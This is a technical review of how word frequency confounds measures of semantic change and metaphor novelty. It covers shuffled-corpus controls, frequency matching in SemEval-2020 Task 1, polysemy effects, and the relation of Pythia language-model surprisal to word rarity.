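| Predictors | SVD, real | SVD, shuffled | PPMI, real | PPMI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% | 8% | 0% |
| Frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% | 9% | 4% |
| Frequency and prototypicality | 65% | 60% | 2% | 0% |

The law of conformity holds only in a much weaker form. With PPMI vectors, frequency explains none of the variance in the shuffled corpus and 8% in the real one. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that frequency probably plays a small role in meaning change.

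The law of innovation did worse. Adding the number of senses to the SVD regression explained only one more percentage point of variance in the real corpus, and four more in the shuffled one. The researchers concluded that they had found no evidence that the number of senses contributed independently of frequency. The PPMI results are less clear because the coefficient for senses was .49 in the real corpus and −.52 in the shuffled one. But the coefficients for frequency had the opposite signs (−.69 and .53), and a regression can give two closely correlated predictors large coefficients that nearly cancel out.

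In 2015, Dubossarsky helped propose a law that words change meaning less when they are more prototypical. A prototypical word is typical of its category, as a robin is a more typical bird than a parrot. This effect also shrank drastically when compared with the control.

A later replication gave more support to the law of conformity. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, used two centuries of American English and a randomly divided version of the same text. Word2vec gives slightly different vectors each time it runs, so Rettenmeier trained it 32 times on each part of the corpus and averaged the aligned results. Before averaging, frequency explained 30% of the variance in measured meaning change in the real corpus and 7% in the random one. After averaging, it explained 31% and 0%.

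With GloVe, another program for learning word vectors, the averaged figures were 62% and 25%, so averaging does not always remove the artefact. The analysis also covered only words that occurred at least 500 times in both decades compared, which leaves out the noisiest vectors. Still, Rettenmeier found differences of around 30 percentage points with three programs, and took this as support for the law.

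Such a difference may include more than changes in meaning. Real decades also differ in topics and genres, and shuffling removes those differences too. Some of the words on Hamilton and colleagues' lists, such as *special* and *cover*, were there because of advertisements on the covers of novels. If a rare word's contexts come from only a few books, such accidents could easily affect it more than they affect a common word.

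### Shuffling as a test of benchmark scores

Shuffling can also show whether a high score on a benchmark depends on real change. *A Wind of Change* (Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues, 2019) compared systems' outputs with human ratings for two sets of German words. DURel covers change over time, and SURel covers differences between general language and the language of cooking. On DURel, one system's correlation with the human ratings fell from .816 to .180 after the researchers shuffled the sentences between periods, which is roughly what should happen if the system detects change.

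On SURel, the same system scored .767, and shuffling made almost no difference. The human ratings in SURel correlated at −.51 with the words' frequency in the cooking texts, so a measure biased by frequency could score well without detecting any difference in meaning. When the researchers reduced every test word to about 50 occurrences in each corpus, the correlation on the shuffled text fell.

A weakness of the control is that words that really changed may still get somewhat higher scores. If a word had one sense in the first period and a different one in the second, shuffling puts both senses in both halves of the corpus. The word's contexts are then more varied than they were in either period, which increases its sampling noise, by the argument about senses above.

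### Repairs to the vectors

Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, tested a repair called *temporal referencing*. It trains a single model on all the periods together, so the vectors are all in the same space and don't need to be aligned. Before training, they label each occurrence of a test word with its decade, so that *computer* in the 1920s and *computer* in the 1960s count as different words. They leave the surrounding words unlabelled, so the model can use the whole corpus to learn about them.

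The researchers measured the effect by subtracting the average distance in a shuffled corpus from the average distance in the real one. For word2vec, this difference rose from .033 with alignment to .059 with temporal referencing. For PPMI, which does not need alignment, it rose only from .028 to .033. They concluded that most of the gain for word2vec came from avoiding alignment.

They also simulated changes of meaning. They divided modern text at random into seven "periods" and gradually added the contexts of one word to another, for instance by replacing *creator* with *maker* in some sentences. This doubled the frequency of each changed word, so they also doubled the frequency of a set of control words by adding more of their ordinary contexts. The control words' distances fell steadily as their frequency rose, although their meaning stayed the same.

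A simple rule then classified a word as changed if its largest movement came at one of the four steps where the researchers had added contexts, and as stable if it came at either of the other two. Random guessing would get a third of the stable words right. Word2vec got 37% right with alignment and 57% with temporal referencing. Temporal referencing also raised overall accuracy from 59% to 70%, but the rule still classified many stable words as changed.

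Hamilton and colleagues took the precaution of starting each period's training from the previous period's vectors, but this method had a different frequency problem. Kaiser, Schlechtweg and colleagues (2020), in *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, varied the length of the vectors from 5 to 1,000 numbers. With longer vectors, the measured change depended more on frequency and agreed less with human ratings. Training for more rounds reduced the bias, and limiting every test word to 200 occurrences eliminated it.

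Hamilton and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that this method might make frequent words move further, because training adjusts their vectors more often. Such a bias would work against the law of conformity, so it could not explain their result.

Kaiser, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Pre- and Post-Processing on type-based Embeddings*, found a simpler remedy for a related problem. They trained vectors on a large corpus, then continued training on the historical texts. More training data produced longer vectors, and accuracy dropped when the vectors had many dimensions. Scaling every vector to length 1 before the second round of training prevented the drop and reduced the correlation with frequency to 0.

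Reducing frequency bias did not always improve results, however. The same researchers tried removing the directions in which the vectors varied most, which tend to encode frequency, and this reduced the bias in both German and English. But even with the best setting for each model, the average correlation with human ratings rose by only .004 in German, compared with about .05 in English.

### Models with a vector for every occurrence

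Newer language models such as BERT produce a different vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the sentence. Researchers often average these vectors within each period before comparing periods. For rare words, these averages still contain a lot of sampling noise.

Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, applied the shuffled control to each word separately. In posts by Liverpool football fans, *shovel* occurred 5 times in 2011–2013 and 35 times in 2017, and the distance between its average BERT vectors for the two periods was .104. When they repeatedly reassigned the 40 occurrences to the two periods at random, the distance was at least that large 2.12% of the time, which would normally count as significant. But they were testing 97 words, and correcting for this raised the figure to 6.05%, so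 they attributed the apparent change to chance.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues drew two random samples from the same corpus and inserted 500 artificial changes. Among the top 177 words, at least 96% had been changed, compared with 86% for a method that ignored words below the best possible frequency cut-off. However, the statistical test accepted fewer than 190 words in each run, although some of the inserted changes were too small for any method to detect.

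Card (2023), in *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings*, instead used BERT to generate five possible substitutes for each occurrence of a word. For *plane*, the substitutes changed from words like *line* and *surface* in the 19th century to *aircraft* and *jet* in the 20th. Card measured how much the distribution of substitutes had changed and found that this score, too, was strongly related to word frequency.

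Card therefore compared each word only with words between half and twice as frequent. A corrected score of .97 means that the word's raw score was at least as high as those of 97% of these words. The corrected scores had an average correlation of .498 with human ratings across five datasets, compared with .477 for a method using one vector per word in each period. But if the law of conformity is real and rare words do change faster, comparing them only with other rare words removes that difference along with the noise.

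## SemEval-2020 Task 1, where test words were matched for frequency

Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) chose the test words for *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, a contest on meaning change, so that a word's frequency would not help predict the answer. The contest drew 186 submissions from 33 teams. One of the organisers, Dubossarsky, had used shuffled corpora three years earlier to show that frequency affects measures of meaning change. The matching worked fairly well for the gold labels, but many systems' outputs still followed frequency closely. The labels also correlated strongly with the number of senses a word has, which the organisers had not matched.

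### From pairs of sentences to change scores

The contest covered four languages, each with texts from two periods. The English texts date from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010, the German from the 19th century and 1946–1990, and the Swedish from 1790–1830 and 1895–1903. The Latin texts date from before and after the start of the Christian era. Systems received these texts and a list of target words (37 in English, 48 in German, 40 in Latin and 31 in Swedish), but no labelled training examples.

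For each English, German and Swedish word, the organisers drew up to 100 uses from each period. Annotators read two uses at a time and rated how closely their meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). Two hundred uses make 19,900 possible pairs, so the annotators rated only a selection. The organisers then sorted each word's uses into groups, which they treated as senses. They looked for the grouping that best kept pairs rated 3 or 4 together and pairs rated 1 or 2 apart.

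Latin has no native speakers, and annotators found it hard to compare two Latin passages, so they compared single uses with dictionary definitions instead. Each word had 30 uses per period and only one annotator.

The organisers illustrate the scores with *cell*. In the first period, the word has 12 uses in the sense of a chamber, 18 in biology and none for a phone. In the second period, the counts are 4, 11 and 18.

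The *binary score* is 1 if the word gained or lost a sense and 0 if it did not. In English, German and Swedish, a sense counts as new if it has at most two uses in the first sample and at least five in the second, and as lost if the reverse is true. In Latin, one use in one sample and none in the other is enough.

The *graded score* measures how much the shares of the senses shifted. If *p* is a sense's share of the uses in the first period, *q* is its share in the second and *m* is the average of the two, then:

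graded score = √(½ × sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* × log₂(*q*/*m*))

This is called the Jensen-Shannon distance. It is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if the two periods have no sense in common. For *cell*, the shares go from (.40, .60, 0) to (.12, .33, .55), which gives a score of about .60.

The binary and graded scores can rank words differently. The Swedish word *ledning* gained a sense, so its binary score is 1, but only 14 of its 72 later uses have that sense, and its graded score is .34. The German word *Eintagsfliege* (mayfly) had the same two main senses in both periods, so its binary score is 0, but their counts went from 12 and 45 to 85 and 6, and its graded score is .66.

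Systems had to predict both scores. The organisers used accuracy for the binary predictions and Spearman correlation for the graded ones.

### A stable partner for each changed word

To find target words, the organisers collected 100 to 200 words that historical dictionaries describe as having changed meaning, and one annotator checked samples of their uses. For each word that passed, the organisers looked for a partner with the same part of speech and a similar frequency in both periods, then checked by hand that its meaning was stable.

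They give an exact rule for Latin. If the changed word occurs *f*₁ times in the first period and *f*₂ times in the second, its partner's counts must fall within these limits:

- first period: from *f*₁ × (1 − *p*) to *f*₁ × (1 + *p*)
- second period: from *f*₂ × (1 − *p*) to *f*₂ × (1 + *p*)

Here *p* is a tolerance between .03 and .15. The organisers raised *p* until every changed word had a partner. If a changed word occurs 200 times in the first period and 1,000 times in the second, a tolerance of .10 allows partners that occur 180 to 220 times in the first and 900 to 1,100 times in the second.

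The rule is looser for changes in frequency than for frequency itself, because a partner can be at the bottom of the allowed range in one period and at the top in the other. With a tolerance of .15, the partner could go from 170 occurrences to 1,150, an increase by a factor of 6.8, compared with 5 for the changed word.

According to *LSCDiscovery* (2022), the organisers of RuShiftEval, a contest for Russian, also chose about half of their 111 nouns to match the other half in frequency.

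### How well the pairing worked

After the annotation, Schlechtweg and colleagues calculated how the gold scores correlated with three properties of the target words:

| Language | Score | Frequency difference | Minimum frequency | Number of senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Binary | −.18 | −.03 | .45 |
| English | Graded | −.29 | −.05 | .72 |
| German | Binary | −.06 | −.11 | .68 |
| German | Graded | .00 | −.02 | .73 |
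| Latin | Binary | .16 | .02 | .14 |
| Latin | Graded | .39 | −.13 | .31 |
| Swedish | Binary | −.04 | −.29 | .45 |
| Swedish | Graded | .00 | −.13 | .75 |

Frequency difference is the absolute difference between the logarithms of a word's frequencies in the two periods. Minimum frequency is the lower of the two frequencies, and number of senses is the lower of the word's sense counts in the two periods.

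Of the 16 correlations with frequency, 13 are between −.20 and .20, so the organisers could fairly call the test sets roughly balanced. The clearest exception is graded change in Latin, where words whose frequency changed more tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of .39.

The pairing could not have prevented this, because it matched changed words with stable ones without regard to how much the changed words had changed. For example, three pairs might have frequency differences of 0, 1 and 2, with graded scores of 0 for the stable words and .2, .5 and .8 for the changed words. The binary score has no correlation with frequency difference, since each pair contains one word of each kind, but the graded score has a Spearman correlation of .25 with it.

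The correlation may also be partly due to chance. In a sample of 40 words, two unrelated properties have a correlation beyond ±.31 about one time in 20, so one such value among 16 is not surprising. Even so, a system that tracks frequency difference will do better on these 40 Latin words, whether or not the correlation would hold for other words.

### More senses, more change

The organisers did not match the words for *polysemy*, which means having several related senses. In English, German and Swedish, a word's number of senses correlates with its graded change at .72 to .75. Ranking the words by number of senses alone would give an average score of .63 over the four languages, while the best system averaged .527. The comparison is unfair to the systems, because the sense counts come from the same annotation as the gold scores and no team could see them. A count of dictionary senses would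 be a fairer baseline, but the official baselines did not include one.

Part of this correlation follows from how the graded score works. If a word has the same single sense in both periods, that sense has a share of 1 in each, so the score is 0. Only a word with at least two senses over the two periods can score higher. The link isn't perfect, because the table uses the lower of the two periods' sense counts. A word that goes from one sense to two counts as having one sense, but its graded score is above 0.

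Sampling error adds to the effect. Suppose a word's uses are evenly divided between two senses and this never changes. Two samples of 100 uses might split 54 to 46 and 47 to 53, which gives a graded score of .06. For a stable word with *k* fairly common senses and *n* uses per sample, the square of the graded score is on average about:

(*k* − 1) / (4 × *n* × ln 2)

With 100 uses per period, a stable word would typically score 0 if it has one sense, .06 if it has two and .10 if it has four. With 30 uses per period, as in Latin, the scores would typically be 0, .11 and .19. These scores are small, but Spearman correlation depends only on rank, and a score of .06 is enough to rank a stable word with two senses above every stable word with one.

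Mistakes in the grouping could have a similar effect. If the procedure splits one real sense into two groups, it raises the number of senses and probably the graded score.

Some of the correlation may still be real, as Hamilton and colleagues' law of innovation would suggest. But *Slangvolution* (Keidar, Opedal and colleagues, 2022) found no causal link from either frequency or number of senses to meaning change in 200 slang and standard words on Twitter. Matching words for frequency also doesn't match them for polysemy, because the two are only partly related. In the study's data, their logarithms had a correlation of .35, so frequency accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in number of senses.

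The systems in the contest made little use of this shortcut. Their outputs almost always correlated less strongly with the number of senses than the gold scores did, and some of the correlations were negative. Newer systems may depend on it more. Many compare the vectors of individual occurrences of a word and measure change by the *average pairwise distance* between early and late ones. Suppose two uses of the same sense are .2 apart on average and two uses of different senses are .8 apart. A stable word with one sense then scores .2, while a stable word with two equally common senses scores .5 because half of the pairs compare different senses.

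The results in Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, partly fit this explanation. With the ELMo model, average pairwise distance correlated with the graded scores at .56 to .61 in English, German and Swedish, where those scores closely follow the number of senses. In Latin, where they do not, the correlation was −.11. But with BERT, the same measure did better in Latin (.37) than in Swedish (.25), so polysemy cannot explain all of these results.

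### Why systems could still follow frequency

Despite the matching, Schlechtweg and colleagues found strong frequency biases in the systems' outputs, with correlations above .8 for a range of models. Systems tended to predict more change for rare words and for words whose frequency had changed a lot. Systems with one vector per word and period were more biased than those with a vector for every occurrence, but they also got the best results, taking seven of the top ten places for binary change and eight of the top ten for graded change.

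Matching reduces *a*, the correlation between frequency and the gold scores, but not *b*, the correlation between frequency and a system's output, because *b* depends on how the system builds its vectors. Both words in a rare pair have noisy vectors. Most target words had frequencies between about 50 and 1,000, so the pairs differed greatly in frequency, and a biased system can give high scores to both words in a rare pair and low scores to both words in a common one.

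This bias limits how well a system can do. A partial correlation, like any correlation, cannot be greater than 1. Putting this limit into the formula for partial correlation gives the highest possible value of *c*, the correlation between the system's output and the gold scores:

*c* ≤ *a* × *b* + √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²))

If the gold scores are unrelated to frequency, *a* is 0 and this becomes:

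*c* ≤ √(1 − *b*²)

If *b* is .8, the limit is √(1 − .64) = .6, so a system whose output has a correlation of .8 with frequency cannot score above .6, however well it represents meaning. The limit is .87 if *b* is .5, and .44 if *b* is .9. The rule also holds for Spearman correlations, which are ordinary correlations between ranks, and it is exact even for a small test set.

The remaining imbalances can change the limit considerably. A system whose output has a correlation of .8 with frequency difference can score at most .34 on graded change in English, where *a* is −.29, but up to .86 in Latin, where *a* is .39.

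Matching therefore turns frequency bias from a possible advantage into a handicap. When *a* is 0, none of a system's score can come from a linear relationship with frequency, so a good score is better evidence that the system detects change. But the ranking then depends partly on how biased each system is. Suppose one system scores .50 and has a correlation of .8 with frequency, while another scores .55 and has no frequency bias. The second ranks higher, but controlling for frequency raises the first system's correlation with the gold scores to .50/.60 = .83, so its output contains more information about meaning change than the second's.

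Gruppi, Adalı and Chen (2020), in *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, deliberately used frequency, combining two measures based on word vectors with a measure of how much a word's frequency had changed. Among the 21 teams with published system descriptions, they had the best graded score in Latin (.462), where frequency difference correlates positively with change in meaning. They came eleventh in English (.228), where the correlation is negative. These results are consistent with the frequency measure helping in Latin and hurting in English, but the evidence is weak, because a team that did not use such a measure scored .460 in Latin.

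### How the pairs came apart

In English, 16 of the 37 words had changed, compared with 17 of 48 in German, 26 of 40 in Latin and 8 of 31 in Swedish. If every changed word had kept its stable partner, half of the words in each language would have changed, so at least 46 of the 156 words have no partner with the opposite label. In Swedish, at most 8 of the 23 stable words still have a changed partner.

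Schlechtweg and colleagues attribute the uneven numbers to words they dropped during annotation. They dropped a word if annotators too often could not decide or if it needed too many additional ratings, but its partner could stay in the test.

A word the organisers chose for its stability could also end up with the same label as its changed partner, because the final labels came from the annotated samples and not from the dictionaries. Suppose a stable Latin word has a rare sense that accounts for 3% of its uses in both periods. There is a 48% chance that this sense appears in only one of the two 30-use samples, and then the word counts as changed. With 100 uses per period and the stricter rule for the other languages, the chance is about 15%.

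The frequency counts contain errors. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, found many cases in the English data where a verb was counted as the target noun *land*, as in a passage about sailing round an island "without landing". Scanning errors were worse in Swedish, where the first 100 lines contained 212 misread words in the early period and 90 in the later one. Each misreading removes an occurrence from the word's count, so a word can seem to become more common just because the later texts are easier to scan. If scanning errors affect one word in a matched pair more than the other, their true frequencies may differ.

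### A frequency baseline that missed the problem

Researchers who match words for frequency must also choose which frequency to match. They could use a word's frequency in the first period, the second period or both together, or the difference or ratio between the two, with or without taking logarithms. A test set can be balanced on one of these variables but not on another. In Swedish, for example, the binary scores have a correlation of −.04 with frequency difference but −.29 with minimum frequency.

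The official frequency baseline ranked words by the difference between their relative frequencies in the two periods, without taking logarithms. It scored only .020 on graded change in Latin, although the difference in log frequency correlates at .39 with the same gold scores. Ranking the Latin words by that log difference would have beaten all but seven of the 21 systems.

The two versions can rank words in opposite orders. Suppose one word goes from 1,000 to 1,300 occurrences per million and another goes from 10 to 40. The plain differences are 300 and 30, so the first word seems to have changed more. The differences in base-10 logarithms are .11 and .60, so the second word ranks higher. Plain differences are large mainly for common words, so they reflect how common a word is as well as how much its frequency changed.

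The baseline is even less informative for binary change. Its accuracy was .432 in English, .650 in Latin and .258 in Swedish, exactly the share of changed words in each language. It also found every changed word in these languages, so it must have labelled every word as changed. In German, it found 15 of the 17 changed words by labelling 41 of the 48 words as changed. The cut-off was evidently much too low, so these accuracies don't show whether a better frequency rule could have separated the two classes.

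The same answers do much better on F1, which the organisers also published because the classes were uneven. The baseline's average F1 was .579, higher than all but four of the 21 systems, because F1 does not count correctly identified stable words.

Kutuzov and colleagues later listed the graded baseline beside their own results, and none of its correlations with the gold scores was statistically significant. But they used the same plain difference, so the lack of significance does not rule out a frequency shortcut either.

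### What 37 words can show

The test sets are small because annotation is expensive. The organisers needed about 100,000 ratings, which took 1,000 hours of work and cost roughly €20,000, twice what they had planned.

Phan-Tat and colleagues calculated how uncertain the results are. They converted a correlation *r* to a scale on which sampling error is approximately normal:

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

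A correlation of .5 corresponds to a *z* of .55. With 37 words, the standard error is .17, so the 95% interval extends .34 in each direction, or from .21 to .71 when converted back to correlations. A system that scores .5 on the English words could therefore do much better or worse on a different set of words. For binary change, each word accounts for 2.1 to 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the language, and an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of 14 to 18 points.

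These intervals somewhat overstate the uncertainty about which of two systems is better. Both systems are tested on the same words, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and a word-by-word comparison can detect smaller differences. Even so, the gap between the two best averages for graded change (.527 and .518) is too small to be strong evidence that one system is better.

By the same calculation, the English correlation of .72 with polysemy has an interval of about .52 to .85, so it remains well above zero despite this uncertainty. The Latin correlation of .39 with frequency difference has an interval of .09 to .63.

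Phan-Tat and colleagues call for larger test sets, tests on whole vocabularies and safeguards against frequency shortcuts. They warn that systems may perform well by tracking frequency instead of meaning. This warning applies more to future test sets than to most of this one, where tracking frequency usually lowers a system's score. In a whole vocabulary, words have no frequency-matched partners, so a biased system could fill the top of its list with rare words.

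### Whether later work checks for frequency

In *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data*, published the same year as the contest, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2020) built an artificial test from SemCor, an English corpus labeled with word senses. They divided the corpus into two "periods" and put different senses of some words into different halves. This produced more change in words with more senses, so they recommended reporting both a frequency baseline and a polysemy baseline.

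On the 148 test words, the frequency baseline had a correlation of .120 with graded change and the polysemy baseline had .349. The systems averaged .159, so a comparison with frequency alone would have made them look better than they were. The best system scored .451, above both baselines. But a system could beat each baseline by combining the two shortcuts, so a partial correlation that controls for both would be a stricter test.

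Anyone can do much of this work for the 2020 systems. *Post-Evaluation Data for SemEval-2020 Task 1*, by Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, contains the gold scores, the teams' submissions, and plots of their predictions against frequency and polysemy.

Two studies from 2026 that used the benchmark did not include such checks in their main results. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested new measures in seven languages. One of them, average minimum distance, matches each use of a word with the most similar use in the other period and averages the distances. A word with a thousand later uses offers more chances of a close match than a word with fifty. The measure should therefore tend to give common words lower change scores than rare ones, even when no meanings have changed.

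The other study, *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026), came from the same group that called for safeguards against frequency shortcuts. They compared the words that fill particular grammatical roles around a target, such as the adjectives that describe *plane*. Ignoring those that occurred only once raised the average graded score from .096 to .229, which suggests that noise from rare words was a serious problem for their method. They did not report whether the scores still depended on the frequency of the target words.

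*Beyond frequency measures* (Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn, 2026) compares frequency directly with measures of meaning. Experts judged which terms had changed meaning in abstracts from astrophysics and language processing. The researchers chose many of the candidate terms because their frequency had risen sharply, so frequency was part of the design. Growth in frequency correlated with the experts' labels at .39 in astrophysics and .18 in language processing, compared with .17 and .13 for the best measures based on word vectors.

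One vector-based measure was much better at the top of its list, where experts agreed with 15 of its first 20 astrophysics terms. But among terms that experts said had changed, its scores correlated with frequency growth at .65 in astrophysics and .69 in language processing. Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn then replaced the scores with the results of a significance test, which reduced these correlations to .16 and .26. The new scores instead correlated at .49 and .55 with a second frequency measure, based on how statistically surprising a term's growth was.

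## Metaphor novelty and the surprisal of language models

A language model's surprisal at a word depends on the rest of the sentence, so it might seem less affected by word frequency than a measure that uses one vector per word. Some researchers have used surprisal to study metaphor. Many metaphors are so familiar that people barely notice them, such as "attacking" an argument. Others are new, as in "the arrested water shone and danced". New metaphors should be hard to predict, so surprisal at the metaphorical word might indicate how novel people will find the metaphor.

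*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 16 models. On a large corpus of rated metaphors, surprisal from the smallest version of GPT-2 had a Spearman correlation of .42 with the novelty ratings. The correlation was weaker for larger models. It was .36 for the largest GPT-2, and in the Qwen2.5 family it fell from .38 at half a billion parameters to about .30 at 14 billion. This is odd if surprisal works by measuring how predictable a word is in context, because larger models are better at predicting words.

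In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) investigated whether word frequency could explain both the correlation and the advantage of small models.

### The ratings and the models

Do Dinh, Wieland and Gurevych (2018) collected the ratings for *Weeding out Conventionalized Metaphors*. They used a corpus of news, fiction, academic writing and conversation in which linguists had already marked the metaphorical words. Crowdworkers read four sentences at a time, each with one marked word, and picked the most novel metaphor and the most conventional one. Each metaphor appeared in six comparisons, and the choices gave it a score between −1 and 1. *Goose-step*, in a sentence about members of a political party, scored .765, while *go through*, in "go through a bad patch", scored −.774.

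Momen and Zarrieß calculated the surprisal of 15,155 of these metaphorical words with Pythia, a family of eight open models. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. For the smallest model, they also used 154 checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training.

They estimated each word's frequency in two ways. One estimate combines several large sources of general English. The other counts how often the word occurs in the text the model had been trained on by each checkpoint, which is possible because Pythia's training data is public. They took the negative logarithm of both, so higher values mean rarer words and the correlations below are positive.

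Word rarity predicted metaphor novelty better than surprisal did in every setting. The correlation between rarity and novelty was .66 when words were counted in general English and .63 when they were counted in the training text. Counts from the first 2 million training tokens predicted novelty almost as well as counts from all 300 billion. Surprisal from the 12-billion-parameter model trained on all 300 billion tokens had a correlation with novelty of only .31.

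### The best result came from a model that knew little but frequency

Surprisal from the smallest model correlated most strongly with novelty after 128 training steps, when the model had processed less than a thousandth of its training text. The correlation was .62 at that point and then fell to about .45. At the same step, surprisal had a correlation of .95 with rarity in the training text and .89 with rarity in general English. By the end of training, these correlations had fallen to about .61 and .57.

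Models learn common tokens first and only later learn to use much of the context. Early in training, a model might give *penumbra* a low probability in every sentence, whether the topic is eclipses or gallery visitors. Its surprisal is then little more than a noisy measure of word frequency. As training continues, the model learns where rare words are likely to occur, and its surprisal depends less on their frequency. Surprisal also depends less on frequency in larger models, because they learn more about rare words from the same text.

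Surprisal is related to frequency even before a model has learned anything useful. After a single training step, the smallest model's surprisal correlated at .29 with rarity in general English. This is probably because rare words tend to consist of several tokens, and a word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens gives every one-token word a surprisal of 10.8 (with natural logarithms) and every two-token word 21.6.

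That is enough to find many of the novel metaphors. Momen and Zarrieß counted metaphors with a score of at least .5 as novel, and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen novel metaphor has higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one, called the *AUC*. Random guessing gives an AUC of .5. The smallest model had an AUC of .80 after one training step, and the largest had .75 after all 143,000 steps.

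### What remains after controlling for frequency

Momen and Zarrieß do not report partial correlations, but their appendix contains the figures needed to calculate them. The partial correlations in the last column of the table were calculated for this report from the other two columns and the correlation of .664 between rarity in general English and novelty.

| Model | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and rarity | Surprisal and novelty, controlling for rarity |
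|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, after 1 step | .221 | .286 | .04 |
| 70M, after 128 steps | .618 | .885 | .09 |
| 70M, after 512 steps | .554 | .730 | .14 |
| 70M, fully trained | .453 | .572 | .12 |
| 410M, fully trained | .374 | .467 | .10 |
| 12B, fully trained | .312 | .396 | .07 |

For the fully trained 70M model, frequency alone would produce a correlation of .664 × .572 = .380. That leaves .073, which the formula's denominator (.613) rescales to .12. At the peak, the remainder is .618 − .664 × .885 = .030, and dividing by .348 gives .09. (Rounding the inputs to two decimals first would give .10.)

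So the checkpoint with the highest correlation contains less information about novelty, beyond what frequency provides, than the fully trained model. If we control for surprisal instead, rarity still has a correlation of .55 with novelty in the fully trained 70M model.

Frequency also accounts for most of the advantage of small models. From the 70M model to the 12B model, the correlation with novelty falls by .141, and the part expected from frequency alone falls by .117. Some of the advantage remains, since the partial correlation also falls, from .12 to .07.

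With 15,155 items, a partial correlation of .12 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it corresponds to only about 1.4% of the variation in novelty ranks that frequency leaves unexplained. The true figure may be lower, because the calculation assumes that the relationships between the ranks are linear and that the frequency estimates are accurate. Counts from Pythia's training text give slightly lower partial correlations, .11 at the end of training and .07 at the peak.

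The calculation also treats frequency as something to remove from the ratings, and that is debatable.

### Whether rarity is part of novelty

The raters may have responded to unusual words as well as to unusual metaphors. They always compared words in different sentences, so a rare word could easily stand out. Do Dinh and colleagues found that *envelop* and *incarnate* had average scores of .53 and .50, while *get* and *see* had −.37 and −.35.

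Reimann and Scheffler (2024), in *When is a Metaphor Actually Novel?*, checked the ratings against a dictionary. They counted a metaphor as novel if the dictionary did not list the meaning it had in the sentence. Of the 536 words they checked with scores above .45, 397 (74%) had a meaning the dictionary listed. One was *gripped*, which scored .545 in a phrase about an atmosphere that "gripped US corporate life". But *pollution* scored only .103 in a description of pornography as "a different kind of pollution", even though the dictionary does not list that sense. Reimann and Scheffler worried that the ratings might mainly reflect how rare the words are.

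On the other hand, one reasonable definition of a novel metaphor is one that people seldom encounter. A metaphorical use of a word can't be more common than the word itself, so every metaphor that uses a rare word, such as *penumbra*, is rare, though metaphors that use common words can be rare too. On this definition, frequency is legitimate evidence of novelty, just as it may be of simplicity, and controlling for it overcorrects. It would still be wrong to credit surprisal with detecting creative uses of words if word frequency does better.

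Defining novelty by whether a dictionary lists the sense does not necessarily avoid the problem. Common words have many listed senses, so a dictionary is more likely to cover any given use of them. This may be why Momen, Sitter and colleagues also found an advantage for small models when they used Reimann and Scheffler's labels. The smallest GPT-2 had an AUC of .79, compared with .72 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

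### Novel and conventional uses of the same word

A cleaner test compares different uses of the same word, so that frequency cannot distinguish them. Momen and colleagues used a set of 104 words that Vicky Lai and colleagues had prepared for a 2009 study of brain responses. Each word ends one sentence as a conventional metaphor and another as a novel one.

Larger models did better on these sentences. The smallest GPT-2 had an AUC of .64, far below its .82 on the rated corpus. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUC of .75, about the same as its .74 on the rated corpus. Larger models within each family also mostly did better on a second set, in which GPT-4o had written 20 sentences for each of ten words.

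These results are the best evidence that surprisal can reflect novelty itself. They also suggest that small models did well on the rated corpus because of word frequency. But the two kinds of data differ in other ways. Lai's team designed its sentences to separate novel from conventional uses clearly. The metaphorical word also always comes last, so a model has processed the rest of the sentence by the time it reaches that word, whereas in ordinary text a metaphor may come at the start.

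Momen and colleagues tried to fix this by showing the models the full sentence with a gap before measuring surprisal at the missing word. For the GPT-2 models, this improved results on the rated corpus but worsened them on both sets that reused the same words. If tested only on the rated corpus, the method would have looked like a better measure of novelty.

### The same pattern in reading times

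People take longer to read words with high surprisal, and psychologists use this to study how readers predict upcoming words. Here too, surprisal from larger models often fits human behavior less well. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, studied this problem using four collections of English reading times and 25 models from four families.

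They found that the advantage of smaller models was greatest for the rarest fifth of words. Large models predict rare words more accurately than people seem to. If an article has mentioned an eclipse, for example, a large model may give *penumbra* a fairly high probability, but a reader may still slow down at it. A regression based on the model's surprisal then predicts too short a reading time.

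Oh and colleagues also followed the Pythia models through training. The fit to reading times improved until about 1,000 steps as the models began to learn rare words, then got worse as they learned to predict them too well. The errors grew faster for larger models. The fit to reading times peaked later than the fit to metaphor novelty, which suggests that reading times depend more on context than the novelty ratings do.

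The regressions already included word frequency as a separate predictor, so a linear effect of frequency cannot fully explain the small models' advantage. Oh and colleagues offer two interpretations. Frequency may affect reading separately from predictability, or large models may have learned so much that their surprisal no longer reflects the frequency effects present in human predictions. In the second case, a better model of human expectations could explain those effects without treating frequency as a separate cause.

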